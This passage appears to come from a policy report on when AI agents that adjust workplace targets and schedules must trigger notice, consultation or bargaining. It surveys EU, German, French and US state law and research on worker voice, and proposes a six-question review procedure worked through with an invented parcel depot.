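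Data-protection authorities can fine a platform for breaking the notice rules, up to the maximum under the EU's general data-protection law, which is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country sets its own penalties for failing to consult, so a platform might risk a larger fine for hiding a small change than for failing to consult on a big one. Italy's data-protection authority imposed similar fines in 2021, of about €2.5 million each, on the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo over opaque systems that scored riders and allocated work, according to OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026).

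Countries may let unions and employers agree on consultation arrangements that differ from the directive's, as long as they respect workers' overall protection, which leaves room for a delegated range. The directive gives no similar freedom to weaken the notice rules. The weekly list in the warehouse's model clause would therefore not be enough for a platform, because the union receives it after the changes. The platform could try to comply by disclosing the range and the formula in advance, though a court might still require notice of each new weight.

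All this depends on national law, because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. The deadline was 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, a Hungarian news report. About ten other countries had finished consulting on their plans or published them, and a few had already adopted parts of the directive. In Germany, the chamber that represents the states was still asking the government for a draft bill in autumn 2026, according to Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*. A platform operating in several countries will therefore face different rules in each for some time.

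### The AI Act's single notice

The EU's AI Act will apply to ordinary employers as well as platforms. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before putting a "high-risk" AI system into service or using it at the workplace. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating workers' performance and allocating tasks according to their individual behaviour. An agent that scores pickers would almost certainly be high-risk, but one that only schedules conveyor repairs probably would not.

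In June 2026, the Council of the EU approved a delay in the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to its *Timeline*. The 16-month delay covers employers' duty to inform workers, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Most breaches by companies that use AI systems carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act deployer complete operator guide*.

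The duty to give notice is a poor fit for an agent because it doesn't require another notice when the system's settings change. A warehouse could tell its pickers in December 2027 that an AI system will evaluate them, then let the agent change the evaluation weights every Monday for years. The employer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs would help a union reconstruct a recent change, but they might not go back far enough to show the target when the union was last consulted.

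Germany's employers' confederation, BDA, wants to abolish even this notice. It argues in *AI at work* (2026) that other EU rules already require employers to inform their staff. This argument is reasonable for companies with an active works council, a body that employees elect to represent them. It is weaker where workers have no representatives, because an employer may be able to meet a general duty to inform staff about working conditions without telling them that software is judging their work.

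### Agreement in Germany

In Germany, the employer often needs the works council's agreement. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires this agreement for introducing or using technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long held that a device falls under the rule if it can monitor people, whether or not the employer intends it to. In 2018 the court refused to make an exception for minor cases, in a dispute about recording attendance in an Excel spreadsheet. An American employer, by contrast, has to bargain only over changes that are material, substantial and significant.

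If the two sides can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board, which has an equal number of members from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement. Unlike in the United States, the employer can't impose its last offer after an impasse, and the works council can't delay a decision indefinitely. If the employer goes ahead before there is an agreement or a decision, the works council can ask a labour court to stop it.

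The rule covers the use of a device as well as its introduction, so it applies to changes made long after installation. Suppose the warehouse agent began using data the company already had to time the pauses between scans. Under American law, it is unclear whether the employer would have to bargain. A German works council would have a strong claim that this was a new use of the system to monitor performance and required the council's agreement.

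The rule applies less clearly to a higher picking target, because it covers monitoring rather than the pace of work. The company could argue that the agent records exactly what it recorded before. The works council could answer that the system judges each picker against the target, so the target is part of how the company uses the system. The council would have a stronger case under other parts of Section 87 if the agent changed shift times or performance-related pay.

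The right to co-determination has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a group works council's request to make a medical technology company block ChatGPT. The company let employees use the chatbot for work through a web browser, with their own private accounts, and published guidelines that required them to label any work it helped to produce. ChatGPT's maker might record what employees typed, but the employer could not see those records, so the court did not think the tool let the employer monitor anyone. The guidelines governed how people did their work, which is not subject to co-determination.

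That was a first-instance ruling in urgent proceedings, and it would be little help to a company whose agent runs on its own systems. The warehouse agent reads scans linked to each picker's name, and managers can see the results. Even if the company promised never to look at them, the agent would still be capable of monitoring people, and that capability is enough under the Federal Labour Court's test.

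### Pilots and replacements in France

Under French law, the works council in a company with at least 50 employees must give an opinion before the employer introduces new technology (Flichy Grangé, *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company*, 2026). The employer may go ahead even if the opinion is negative, but courts have been willing to stop employers from using AI tools until the consultation is over. In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal ordered a company to suspend its AI tools until the works council had been fully consulted.

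Several earlier disputes were about whether trying out a tool counts as introducing it. In January 2024 a court in Paris considered a platform on which employees recorded the time they spent on each task, so the company could compare it with a standard time. The company called the platform a temporary experiment. According to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French legal weekly, the judge accepted that an employer can study a tool before consulting anyone. But this employer had already decided to introduce a new system for measuring employees' engagement, so the trial was a step in carrying out that decision.

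A judge in Nanterre took the same approach in February 2025. The company had put several AI applications into what it called a pilot phase, and all the employees concerned were using them at least in part. It had begun consulting the works council only after repeated requests, and it did not wait for the council's opinion. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation ended, with a penalty of €1,000 a day for non-compliance, and awarded the council €5,000 in provisional damages.

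A genuine trial can still be exempt from the duty to consult. In February 2026 the Paris court decided that a company did not have to consult its works council about a four-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation* reports that the employees were volunteers, the tool was not meant for any particular job, and it did not change how the company organised work. The judge added that higher productivity is not in itself a risk to health. That reasoning is fair for an assistant that helps people draft emails, but a higher picking target raises productivity by making people work faster, which can put their health at risk.

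French judges have also considered cases where a company replaces one tool with another, which is closer to what an agent's supplier does with each update. The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) concerned CS Group, which had used software in two business units to record employees' skills and generate CVs. When the licence ran out, the company planned to replace the software with two new programs. The old software already had AI features, and the judge accepted that the new programs did not do substantially more.

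The judge required consultation anyway, because the programs would cover every employee and supply data for annual reviews. *Déploiement de l'IA*, by the law firm CMS, contrasts this with a September 2025 case in which a new version of a human-resources chatbot needed no consultation, since it added no functions likely to affect employees. CMS thinks judges have sometimes stretched the idea of "new technology" too far. That criticism is reasonable as a reading of those two words, but a test based on effects suits AI agents much better, because an update that changes who gets a warning matters to workers even if the supplier lists no new features.

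### Warehouse quotas in US states

At least four US states (California, New York, Minnesota and Washington) require large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing. Under these laws, a quota is a work standard that can lead to punishment if a worker misses it. In California, for example, the standard may require a certain speed or a certain quantity within a set time. The written description must include the number of tasks, the period and the possible punishment. Raising the threshold for a warning from 90 to 94 per cent of target would therefore make the old description inaccurate, even if the target itself did not change.

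The states differ most in when employers must notify workers of a changed target. Suppose the agent decides at 2 a.m. on Tuesday to raise the target from 100 items an hour to 108. In Minnesota, the employer must provide a new written description at least one working day before an increase, so the new target could not apply until Wednesday. For a reduction, the employer need only provide the description by the time it starts. In Washington, the new target could apply on Tuesday if the employer told the pickers before it applied to them, but the employer would also have to provide an updated written description within two business days.

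California's statute requires employers to provide the quota description when a worker is hired and sets no deadline for disclosing later changes. But an employer may not punish a worker for missing a quota it has not disclosed. If the pickers' papers still listed a quota of 100, the company could not discipline someone who collected 103 for missing a new quota of 108. New York's law closely follows California's.

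These states also forbid quotas that keep workers from taking their breaks or using the toilet, even if the employer gives notice. Workers in California who think a quota has kept them from taking breaks can ask for a description of it and their own speed data from the last 90 days. The employer must supply both within 21 days. A company whose agent changes the quota every hour would need to keep a record of every value to answer such a request properly.

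In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, or $100 each. Amazon said it did not have fixed quotas and assessed workers partly by comparing them with their peers. García-Brower answered that this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. Amazon appealed. The commissioner's position makes sense, because workers can't know what speed is required of them if it depends on how fast everyone else is working. The crew average at the Phoenix warehouse had the same fault, and so would an agent that ranked pickers against each other and warned the slowest tenth.

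None of the four states requires employers to consult workers about a new quota. In Minnesota, for example, a picker gets a day's notice of a new quota of 108 items an hour but has no right to propose 104 instead.

### The triggers compared

The table shows who must be told about a change under each law and whether they can stop it. The AI Act requirement shown here applies from December 2027, and the directive's requirements depend on national law.

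| Law | Trigger | Who is told or consulted, and when | Can the change be blocked? | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform Work Directive: notice | Changes affecting working conditions, the organisation of work or monitoring | Workers and their representatives, before the change | No | Data-protection fines |
| Platform Work Directive: consultation | Decisions likely to lead to a new system or substantial changes in its use | Representatives, before the decision; workers are told directly if they have none | Only if national law allows it | Set by each country |
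| AI Act | Use of a high-risk system at work | Workers and their representatives, before use | No | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
| Germany | Introduction or use of a device that can monitor workers | Works council, before use | Yes, until it agrees or the conciliation board decides | Court order to stop |
| France | New technology that affects work | Works council, before the employer puts it into use | Only until the consultation ends | Suspension, daily penalties and damages |
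| California, New York | A quota that can lead to discipline | Each worker, at hire; a new quota needs disclosure before the employer can enforce it | Only if it prevents breaks or breaches similar limits | Fines or court action; no discipline for an undisclosed quota |
| Minnesota | A new or changed quota | Each worker, one working day before an increase | As in California | State enforcement or court action |
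| Washington | A new or changed quota | Each worker, before it applies, and in writing within two business days | As in California | State penalties |

The AI Act is worded for a system that launches once. That would work for a camera system that stays the same for ten years, but an agent's launch may be the least important moment for workers, since its settings can be harmless on the first day and harsh by the sixth month. The term "new technology" in the French code has the same weakness as written. French courts have partly made up for it by looking at effects, and by requiring a new consultation at each stage when an employer carries out a measure through a series of decisions. Nobody has yet applied the rule on staged decisions to an agent that makes a new decision every week.

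The quota laws have the opposite problem, because any new number counts as a change. If an agent reset the target at the start of every hour, 50 pickers on an eight-hour shift in Washington would receive 400 notices a day between them, and most would soon stop reading them. In Minnesota, the agent could raise the target hourly only if it set each increase a working day ahead. The employer can avoid both problems as the warehouse's model clause does, by keeping the number used for discipline at 100 while the agent varies a separate target.

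The phrase "substantial changes in the use of" a system is the most useful wording for an agent that adjusts settings often. Small corrections don't require consultation under this wording, but a new purpose or a new way of scoring people does, even when the software is the same. The phrase doesn't specify a starting point, so a company that borrows it should measure each change from the last setting it consulted on.

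The German term "use" is broader still, and requiring the works council to approve every adjustment separately would be unworkable. Before the agent starts, the employer and the works council can instead sign a works agreement that sets the range within which the agent may make adjustments itself, which data it may read, and what managers may do with the results.

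## What consultation costs and what it improves

A company negotiating the range of changes its agent can make without consultation has to decide how wide that range should be. If the range is narrow, the agent will often have to stop and wait for people, and if it is wide, the agent will make more changes that workers might have improved or prevented. The choice depends on how much time and money a consultation takes and how often it leads to a better decision, but there is little direct evidence on either.

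### The cost of waiting

Employers have good reasons to want few triggers for consultation. In *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, a guide for human-resources executives, Brenscheidt (2026) argues that AI changes faster than employers and works councils can negotiate. If they must reopen talks every time a model is retrained, the timetable for installing a system can collapse. Works councils may also need outside experts, who take time and money to arrange. He calls a promise that a person will review every decision "operationally untenable".

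Some rough arithmetic supports him. Suppose an agent adjusts 20 settings a week, and each consultation takes two managers and two workers' representatives an hour. Consulting on every adjustment would take 80 person-hours a week, the equivalent of two full-time jobs. If triggers required consultation on only one adjustment in ten, it would take eight person-hours.

Delay also costs money. If talks over the December target lasted ten shifts, the warehouse would pay its four temporary workers for 300 hours, or $6,000 at an assumed $20 an hour. Not all of that is lost efficiency, because under the higher target the regular pickers would have done the same work by working faster for the same pay. Much of the apparent cost of consultation therefore reflects a dispute over whether the warehouse pays for the extra work or the regular pickers do it for no extra pay.

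Brenscheidt recommends that agreements separate material changes, which need new negotiations, from smaller updates, which need only notice and a review window. He adds that companies that brief the works council before any particular system comes up report shorter negotiations, though he gives no figures. His argument against consulting on everything is strong, but it is much weaker when applied to large changes.

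Some economists fear a bigger cost, that workers with a share of control would consume a company's assets and that investors would stop supplying capital. Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted this in 1979. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reviews the research on codetermination, the European practice of giving workers a role in running companies. Much of that research tests Jensen and Meckling's prediction.

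### What workers know, and what targets can do to them

The best argument for consultation is that workers have information the agent lacks. Suppose pickers spend 12 minutes of each 7.5-hour shift queuing for carts, and the agent counts those minutes as available for picking. Its estimate of how much they can pick will be almost 3 per cent too high. Any picker could easily explain the mistake, but the agent might never detect it from the scanner data.

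Workers also argue that targets set without consulting them can cause injuries, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Insurance Journal's *California Enacts Nation's First Law Regulating Warehouse Labor Quotas* (2021) cites press reports that Amazon's workers suffered serious injuries in 2020 at nearly double the rate of the rest of the warehousing industry. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quotas, because Amazon's warehouses may differ from others in their equipment, layout and record-keeping.

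California's quota law should produce better data, but not enough to show whether high quotas cause injuries. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *AB 701 Legislative Report*, the Labor Commissioner must report on quotas in warehouses with above-average injury rates. Researchers would also need the quotas of warehouses where few people get hurt.

Other research is less directly relevant. The Upjohn Institute's *Higher minimum wages bring an unexpected cost* (2026) describes a study of California from 2000 to 2019, in which a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage led to about 4 per cent more injuries among low-wage workers. If employers made up for the higher wages by demanding faster work, the result would support the workers' fear. But the researchers measured wages, not quotas, and a faster pace is only one possible explanation. None of this research shows how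 a higher target affects turnover either.

The evidence on pay and trust is mixed. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, cites surveys in which workers under algorithmic management reported more stress, heavier workloads and less trust. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports the result in its title and cites studies in which people worked more productively under AI because they valued its consistency, particularly if they expected a human manager to be biased. An employer might take this as a reason not to worry about consultation, but it could equally be a reason to consult. If people keep working just as hard when an agent underpays them, the company can't rely on falling output to detect the underpayment.

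### A voice without a veto in Finland

The closest large-scale evidence on consultation comes from Finland. A law that took effect in 1991 gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation in management. Most companies that complied set up an advisory council. If a company and its workers couldn't agree on a form of representation, the workers could claim 20 per cent of the seats on a board or management group. Both arrangements let workers give their views but gave them very little power to decide.

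In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024) compared companies that had 150 to 250 employees before the law with companies that had 50 to 149. They followed both groups until 1997 and measured how much more the larger companies changed after 1991. This design largely avoids the usual problem that well-run companies may be the ones that choose to listen to their staff.

Output per worker, measured as value added, rose by about 7 per cent more in the larger companies. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 1 to about 14 per cent, and a version with fewer controls gave a smaller effect that could have been zero. Profit margins didn't change. Workers were no less likely to leave for other jobs and took as much sick leave as before. They were about 2 percentage points (14 per cent) less likely to lose a job and end up out of work, although this was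 during a severe recession.

A second Finnish reform makes the 7 per cent look less dependable as a forecast. In 2008 the country extended shop-floor representation, which gives workers rights to information and consultation, to companies with 20 to 29 employees. Employers' associations had warned that it would overwhelm small firms with bureaucracy. Harju and colleagues compared these companies with slightly smaller and slightly larger ones and found little effect on productivity, wages, survival or turnover. This result may be the better guide, because the people a warehouse would consult about a target are more like shop-floor representatives than an advisory council.

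Both reforms gave workers an ongoing voice, but neither tested the effect of discussing a particular change with workers before making it. Finnish workers also already had considerable influence. Harju and colleagues contrast their results with field experiments in Indian garment factories and Chinese manufacturing, where measures such as anonymous surveys raised job satisfaction and reduced resignations. An American warehouse without a union might resemble those factories more than it resembles a Finnish company, in which case consultation could have a larger effect there.

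The evidence goes against the prediction about investment. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) studied a 1994 German reform that ended compulsory board seats for workers in newly incorporated companies. Companies with workers on the board had long-term capital stocks 40 to 50 per cent larger than those without, and paid similar wages. But board members vote on strategy, so we can infer little from this about what it costs a company to consult workers on picking targets.

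The wider literature is less favourable but not alarming. Of 30 studies of German board seats in the 2021 review, 10 found that company performance improved, 11 found no effect and 9 found that it got worse. Companies in Germany, Norway and Finland also don't keep their workforces just below the size at which the laws apply, as they might if the laws were expensive. But the most common reason Finnish workers gave for not using their right to representation was that their employer opposed it.

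Jäger and colleagues think the effects are small partly because most of these laws give workers little authority. This should worry supporters of consultation as much as it reassures employers, since a procedure that leaves every decision with the company may be inexpensive partly because it changes so little.

### Works councils and robots in Germany

German works councils have more power, and their effects on workers are clearer. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) studied plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched production workers in these plants with similar workers in plants that had no robots, then compared the results for plants with and without a works council.

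Works councils raised the probability that a worker stayed at the plant by about 4 percentage points. Workers aged 55 and over were also about 2 points more likely to have a job, at that plant or elsewhere. Average wages didn't change, but people in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5 per cent more than they would have without a council, because they avoided pay cuts. The effect on retention appeared only where replacement workers were easy to find, because employers who had trouble hiring kept their workers with or without a council.

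Plants with a council had as many robots per worker as plants without one, and a larger share of the powerful kind that operates behind a safety fence. They also trained a larger share of their workers, and the gap grew from about 5 percentage points to 15 as plants installed the robots. Their productivity grew faster afterwards, but Findeisen and colleagues say that their comparisons between plants don't establish cause. In German data from 2016, however, workplaces with a council had less digital equipment overall, although councils seemed to encourage it where many jobs were physically demanding.

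These figures measure co-determination, not consultation. German works councils can fight dismissals in court, and a company that only has to consult its workers might not have kept the same people. Councils are also much more common in large plants. The researchers allowed for this, but plants whose workers organise a council may differ in other ways too.

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, surveyed managers about AI at 440 German companies in 2025, all of which had works councils, and interviewed council members at 233. Where managers regularly involved the council, co-determination was mostly cooperative. Where they didn't, the two sides typically fought over how long pilots could last, whether to bring in outside experts, and how the company could use performance data. This suggests that leaving people out also causes problems. But cooperative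 companies may have better managers, and the survey doesn't show whether involvement or cooperation came first. The number of companies with a special agreement on AI rose from four in the 2024 survey to 31, so most of this experience is very recent.

### Surveys and an experiment on algorithmic management

Firms were already using software for much of this managing before agents arrived. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90 per cent said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 40 per cent in Japan and an average of 79 per cent in four European countries. The definition includes even simple scheduling software, so these aren't figures for AI agents.

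Sixty per cent of managers thought the tools improved their decisions. Nearly two-thirds of managers who used them had at least one concern. The most common was unclear responsibility for wrong decisions, at 28 per cent, and 27 per cent said the tools did too little to protect workers' health. These are managers' opinions, and the survey didn't compare them with data on injuries or output.

Almost two-thirds of firms said they consulted workers or their representatives, but TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) points out that firms mainly consulted managers. The figure therefore doesn't show that consulting other workers is already normal or affordable. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that consultation is correlated with better outcomes for workers, but firms that consult may also pay better or train more, which could explain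 the correlation.

One experiment examined consultation itself. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) took a simulated management system to three German manufacturers and varied its design in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed it and agreed on a design they thought would keep the productivity gains and make the jobs better. This is the most relevant result for a company designing an agent, but one of the least certain, because it rests on the participants' judgement of a simulation in three firms. Milanez calls for larger studies in other industries and countries.

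The Oxford Internet Institute's project *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, which runs until September 2028, will combine German company records with new surveys to study how works councils affect the AI that firms adopt. The institute describes worker voice in this area as "largely unstudied".

### Managers with too many requests

Consultation can also fail because the manager who has to answer the workers stops reviewing proposals carefully. A manager with an hour a day for an agent's proposals can give five of them 12 minutes each. With 120 proposals, each gets 30 seconds, which is not enough time to read the workers' objections, let alone check a forecast. The manager may then approve almost everything, and consultation will have delayed the changes without producing a real decision.

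That is a reasonable fear, but none of the studies above measured how approval rates or mistakes change as requests pile up. Brenscheidt's objection to reviewing every decision is practical advice, not a finding. A company could test this cheaply before its agent goes live by giving one group of managers five simulated proposals a day and another group 50, with the same kinds of mistake in both sets, such as a forecast that ignores rest breaks. The share of mistakes each group caught would show how many requests a manager can handle. Grouping requests might help, but only if managers still read each one.

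### What is measured and what is assumed

| Claim | What researchers have measured | What is still an assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultation causes costly delays | No hours or costs in the studies above | The size of the cost, and how fast it grows with the number of triggers |
| A say for workers deters investment | No such effect from board seats in Germany or representation in Finland | That frequent talks about an agent's settings are equally harmless |
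| Consultation raises productivity | About 7 per cent after one Finnish reform, little after another | That discussing individual changes would produce a gain |
| Consultation reduces resignations | No clear effect in Finland; fewer resignations in experiments in India and China | Which result applies to an American warehouse |
| Consultation protects jobs | Better retention with German works councils when robots arrived | That workers would get this protection without a veto |
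| Consultation prevents injuries | No change in sick leave in Finland | That quotas cause the injuries and that consultation would stop the harmful ones |
| Busy reviewers approve too readily | Nothing in the studies above | The number of requests at which it starts |

### A trial for changes made by agents

To measure the effect of consultation, a trial has to vary consultation and keep the agent the same. An American employer can't do that by refusing to bargain with half of its unionised workers. It could run the trial inside a delegated range, giving some workers more consultation than the contract requires and nobody less.

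Suppose a company has 30 unionised warehouses, and the same agent sets a weekly picking target in each, within the same agreed limits. Researchers assign the warehouses at random to three groups of ten:

- In the first, the agent applies each new target at once.
- In the second, it announces the target a week ahead, with no discussion.
- In the third, it also proposes the target a week ahead, and a manager hears the workers' representatives and answers them before deciding.

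Comparing the first two groups shows how much the company loses by waiting, and comparing the second and third shows what the discussion adds. Without the second group, the company couldn't tell a useless discussion from a useful one whose benefit was offset by the delay.

The system should save each of the agent's original proposals. Researchers could then count how often representatives supplied a fact the agent lacked, and check whether the revised target predicted the pickers' output more accurately than the original. They should also record late trucks, meeting hours, earnings, warnings, resignations and reports of pain, and survey workers anonymously about trust.

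Thirty warehouses would be enough to detect only fairly large effects. If changes in productivity typically vary between warehouses by about 4 per cent (the standard deviation), ten in each group would give the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 per cent. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 40 in each group. To detect a fall in injuries from five per 100 workers a year to four, the trial would need around 7,000 workers in each group for a year, and more if injuries cluster in particular warehouses. A single company would probably have to measure reports of pain and strain instead, which are more common.

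Researchers have run similar experiments before. In *Overcoming Resistance to Change*, Coch and French (1948) made small changes to the work of four groups in a clothing factory, using a different method for each. With so few groups, one good supervisor could distort the result, which is a reason to use many warehouses. *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?* reports a more recent randomised field experiment on algorithmic control, run with one of Asia's largest delivery riders' unions, so a union can be a partner in this kind of research.

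The company and the union should agree before the trial how they will use the results. If representatives rarely improve small changes to the target, and workers in the third group are no better off than those in the second, the union could accept a wider range in return for something its members value more. If representatives regularly catch mistakes like the queue for carts, the range should be narrower, even if the talks delay a few trucks.

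## Writing the review triggers, with a delivery depot as example

Until someone runs such a trial, a company has to judge for itself when an agent should stop. It can do so consistently by turning the tests from labour law into a written procedure and treating the numbers in it as provisional. The procedure described here puts every change the agent proposes through six questions in a fixed order, leading to one of four outcomes.

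### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What happens to the setting | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act and log | The agent changes it at once and records the old value, the new value and the reason | Nothing, unless they want to check the log |
| Notify | It changes once workers and their representatives have had notice | They can object, but the change goes ahead |
| Consult first | It stays where it is | A manager presents the proposal, hears the representatives, answers them and decides |
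| Obtain agreement | It stays where it is | The union agrees, or the change does not happen |

When the law requires a unionised American employer to bargain over a change, "consult first" has to mean "bargain first", so a manager's written answer alone doesn't release the setting. The software should record whether consultation or bargaining is required, because a system set up only for consultation would release the change too early.

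A single contract can use several of these outcomes. Under the *National Agreement* between the US Postal Service and the National Association of Letter Carriers (NALC), the employer informs the union of changes to the rules on carriers' duties. On routes in holiday resorts, the employer discusses the length of the busy season with the local union before deciding it. If carriers use their own vehicles, the local manager must agree the payment with each of them in writing.

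### Six questions in order

1. Does a contract or a law fix the term? If a contract fixes it, obtain agreement. If a law forbids the change, reject the proposal.
2. Is the subject bargainable? If it clearly isn't, act and log, unless a law requires notice.
3. Does the proposal create a new rule? If so, consult first.
4. Does it fall inside a delegated range? If so, act and log, and report the change as the clause requires.
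5. Is the total effect since the last consulted setting above the limit? If so, consult first.
6. Can the change lead to discipline or lost pay? If so, consult first. If not, notify.

The question about contracts and laws comes first because no later answer can override it. If the size of the change came first, an agent could move a contractual start time by two minutes without triggering a review. Whether the change is open to bargaining comes next because that question quickly clears most changes. A delivery agent spends much of its time reordering stops, and checking each new sequence against a workload limit would help nobody.

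The check for a new rule has to come before the checks on range and size. A delegated range covers the values of a rule that both sides already know, so a new rule can't fall inside one, and a percentage can't measure it. The range check has to come before the size limit, or the limit would stop adjustments the union had already accepted. If the union had agreed to a range of 4 per cent either way, a general limit of 3 per cent would block part of that range.

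The last two questions could go in either order, since a "yes" to either means consulting first. The size question comes earlier because a program can calculate the answer from the baseline record. Someone has to trace which other systems and supervisors use the setting to answer the question about discipline and pay.

That last question deliberately makes the procedure stricter than American law probably is. A rise of half a per cent in a target that can lead to warnings would require consultation, although the Board might well think it immaterial. A company that finds this excessive can negotiate a range for that target, or keep the number it uses for discipline separate from the one the agent adjusts. A German depot would need stricter outcomes for some changes, because its works council has to agree to any new use of a system that can monitor people.

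When an answer is doubtful, the proposal should take the stricter path. Suppose that holding a harmless change for a week costs $300, and that releasing one that needed consultation costs $6,000 in back pay, meetings and corrected records. Holding a change is then cheaper on average if there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that it needs consultation. These figures are invented, but the gap between them is plausible given the remedies the Board can order.

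Security guidance treats doubtful cases the same way. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and five other cyber-security agencies, recommends that agents stop and pass uncertain cases to a person. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends blocking an action by default if no approval policy covers it or if the approver is unreachable. Both documents are mainly about security and reliability, so they support the default for doubtful cases but give little guidance on which work rules matter.

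A strict default could leave the depot with too many doubtful cases to handle. To prevent this, a manager can rule on them once a day and send the union a copy of each ruling. Adding the rulings to the written procedure should keep the same doubt from coming up again.

### Six proposals at an invented depot

Suppose a parcel depot employs 60 drivers and 35 sorters, and one union represents them all. Drivers spend 7.5 hours of each shift on their routes, with a target of 18 stops an hour. Anyone whose weekly average falls below 90 per cent of target gets a warning. The contract fixes the start of the shift at 7 a.m. but doesn't mention the target or let the company set it alone. It also lets the depot's AI agent add up to 15 minutes to a route to avoid a closed road, as long as the extra time doesn't count against the driver. For everything else, the depot uses a 3 per cent limit, measured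 from the last setting that went through consultation. In one week, the agent makes six proposals.

The agent proposes a new order for one driver's 135 stops, to save fuel. The stops, parcels, hours and breaks stay the same, so management can decide the order without consultation, and the agent can make the change and log it. Two forecasts of a finishing time rarely match exactly, so the depot ignores differences of up to five minutes. It measures the difference from the last route that went through consultation, because otherwise an agent could lengthen the day by four minutes every week without triggering a review. If the agent used the time it saved to add stops, that would be a separate proposal about workload.

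It also proposes raising the drivers' target from 18 stops an hour to 19. This would cut the time for each stop, including the drive to it, from 200 seconds to about 189. At the old pace, the extra stops would take another 25 minutes a shift. The 5.6 per cent rise is above the limit, so the depot has to consult first, in this case by bargaining. The warning line would also rise, from 16.2 stops an hour to 17.1, so a driver who averages 17 would now get a warning. There may be a good reason for the change, such as new vans that are quicker to unload, and the two sides should test that reason in the talks.

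The sorting target is a closer case. It was 500 parcels an hour when the union was last consulted, and the agent has already raised it by 1 per cent twice. The depot doesn't use it for discipline or pay, only to decide how many sorters each shift needs. It is unsettled whether an estimate used for staffing is bargainable, so the depot treats it as bargainable. The first two rises led only to notices. A third rise of 1 per cent would bring the target to about 515, which is 3.03 per cent above 500 and just over the limit.

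A program that added up the three rises would get exactly 3 per cent, which isn't *above* the limit, so the check has to compare the proposed value with the last consulted one. The margin of 0.03 points is unimportant in itself, but the third rise could affect staffing. The depot sorts 17,500 parcels an hour. After two rises, 34 sorters working at the target would handle about 17,340, so the shift would still need all 35. After the third, they would handle about 17,515, and the depot could move one person to another job.

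Next, the agent proposes adding customer ratings to the score that decides who chooses shifts first, with a weight of 20 per cent. This is a new rule, so it needs review whatever its size, and it could change who chooses first. Suppose one driver scores 90 on the existing criteria and 60 with customers, and another scores 86 and 90. With ratings included, the first driver's score falls to 84 and the second's rises to 86.8, so the second driver now chooses before the first. Drivers may object that customers mark them down for a parcel that left the warehouse late. If the contract awarded shifts by seniority, as the letter carriers' contract does for their assignments, the depot would need the union's agreement.

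The agent then proposes starting the shift at 6:45 a.m. to avoid traffic. Drivers would finish 15 minutes earlier and work the same hours, so the change would not set off a trigger based on working time. But the contract fixes the start at 7, so the depot needs the union's agreement, and the union can refuse to discuss it. The question about the contract comes first because a change that leaves hours the same can still disrupt a driver's life, for example if the driver takes a child to school at 6:45.

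In the last example, roadworks close a street, and the agent sends three drivers on a detour that adds 12 minutes each. This is within the delegated range, so the agent can make the change and log it. Roadworks don't belong under the emergency procedure, because they happen regularly. USPS and NALC's *Joint Contract Administration Manual* (2025) quotes a contract definition under which an emergency is unforeseen, calls for immediate action and "is not expected to be of a recurring nature". The depot can also adopt IMDA's suggestion of asking for approval when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median, since a route that long may mean the agent has misread the map.

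| Proposal | What settles it | Outcome | Design choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reorder a driver's stops | The subject isn't bargainable | Act and log | Five-minute tolerance |
| Raise the drivers' target from 18 to 19 | Total effect of 5.6 per cent | Consult first | 3 per cent limit |
| Raise the sorting target by 1 per cent for the third time | Total effect of 3.03 per cent | Consult first | 3 per cent limit; treating staffing estimates as bargainable |
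| Add customer ratings at 20 per cent | It is a new rule | Consult first | No minimum weight for a new criterion |
| Move the start from 7 a.m. to 6:45 | The contract fixes the time | Obtain agreement | None |
| Avoid a closed road | It is inside a delegated range | Act and log | 15-minute range; check on routes twice the median length |

None of these thresholds comes from a statute or a decision. The 15-minute range binds the company because it is in the contract, but the negotiators could have chosen 10 or 20 minutes. Staying under its own limit gives the depot no legal defence.

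### Subject, size, consequence and reversibility

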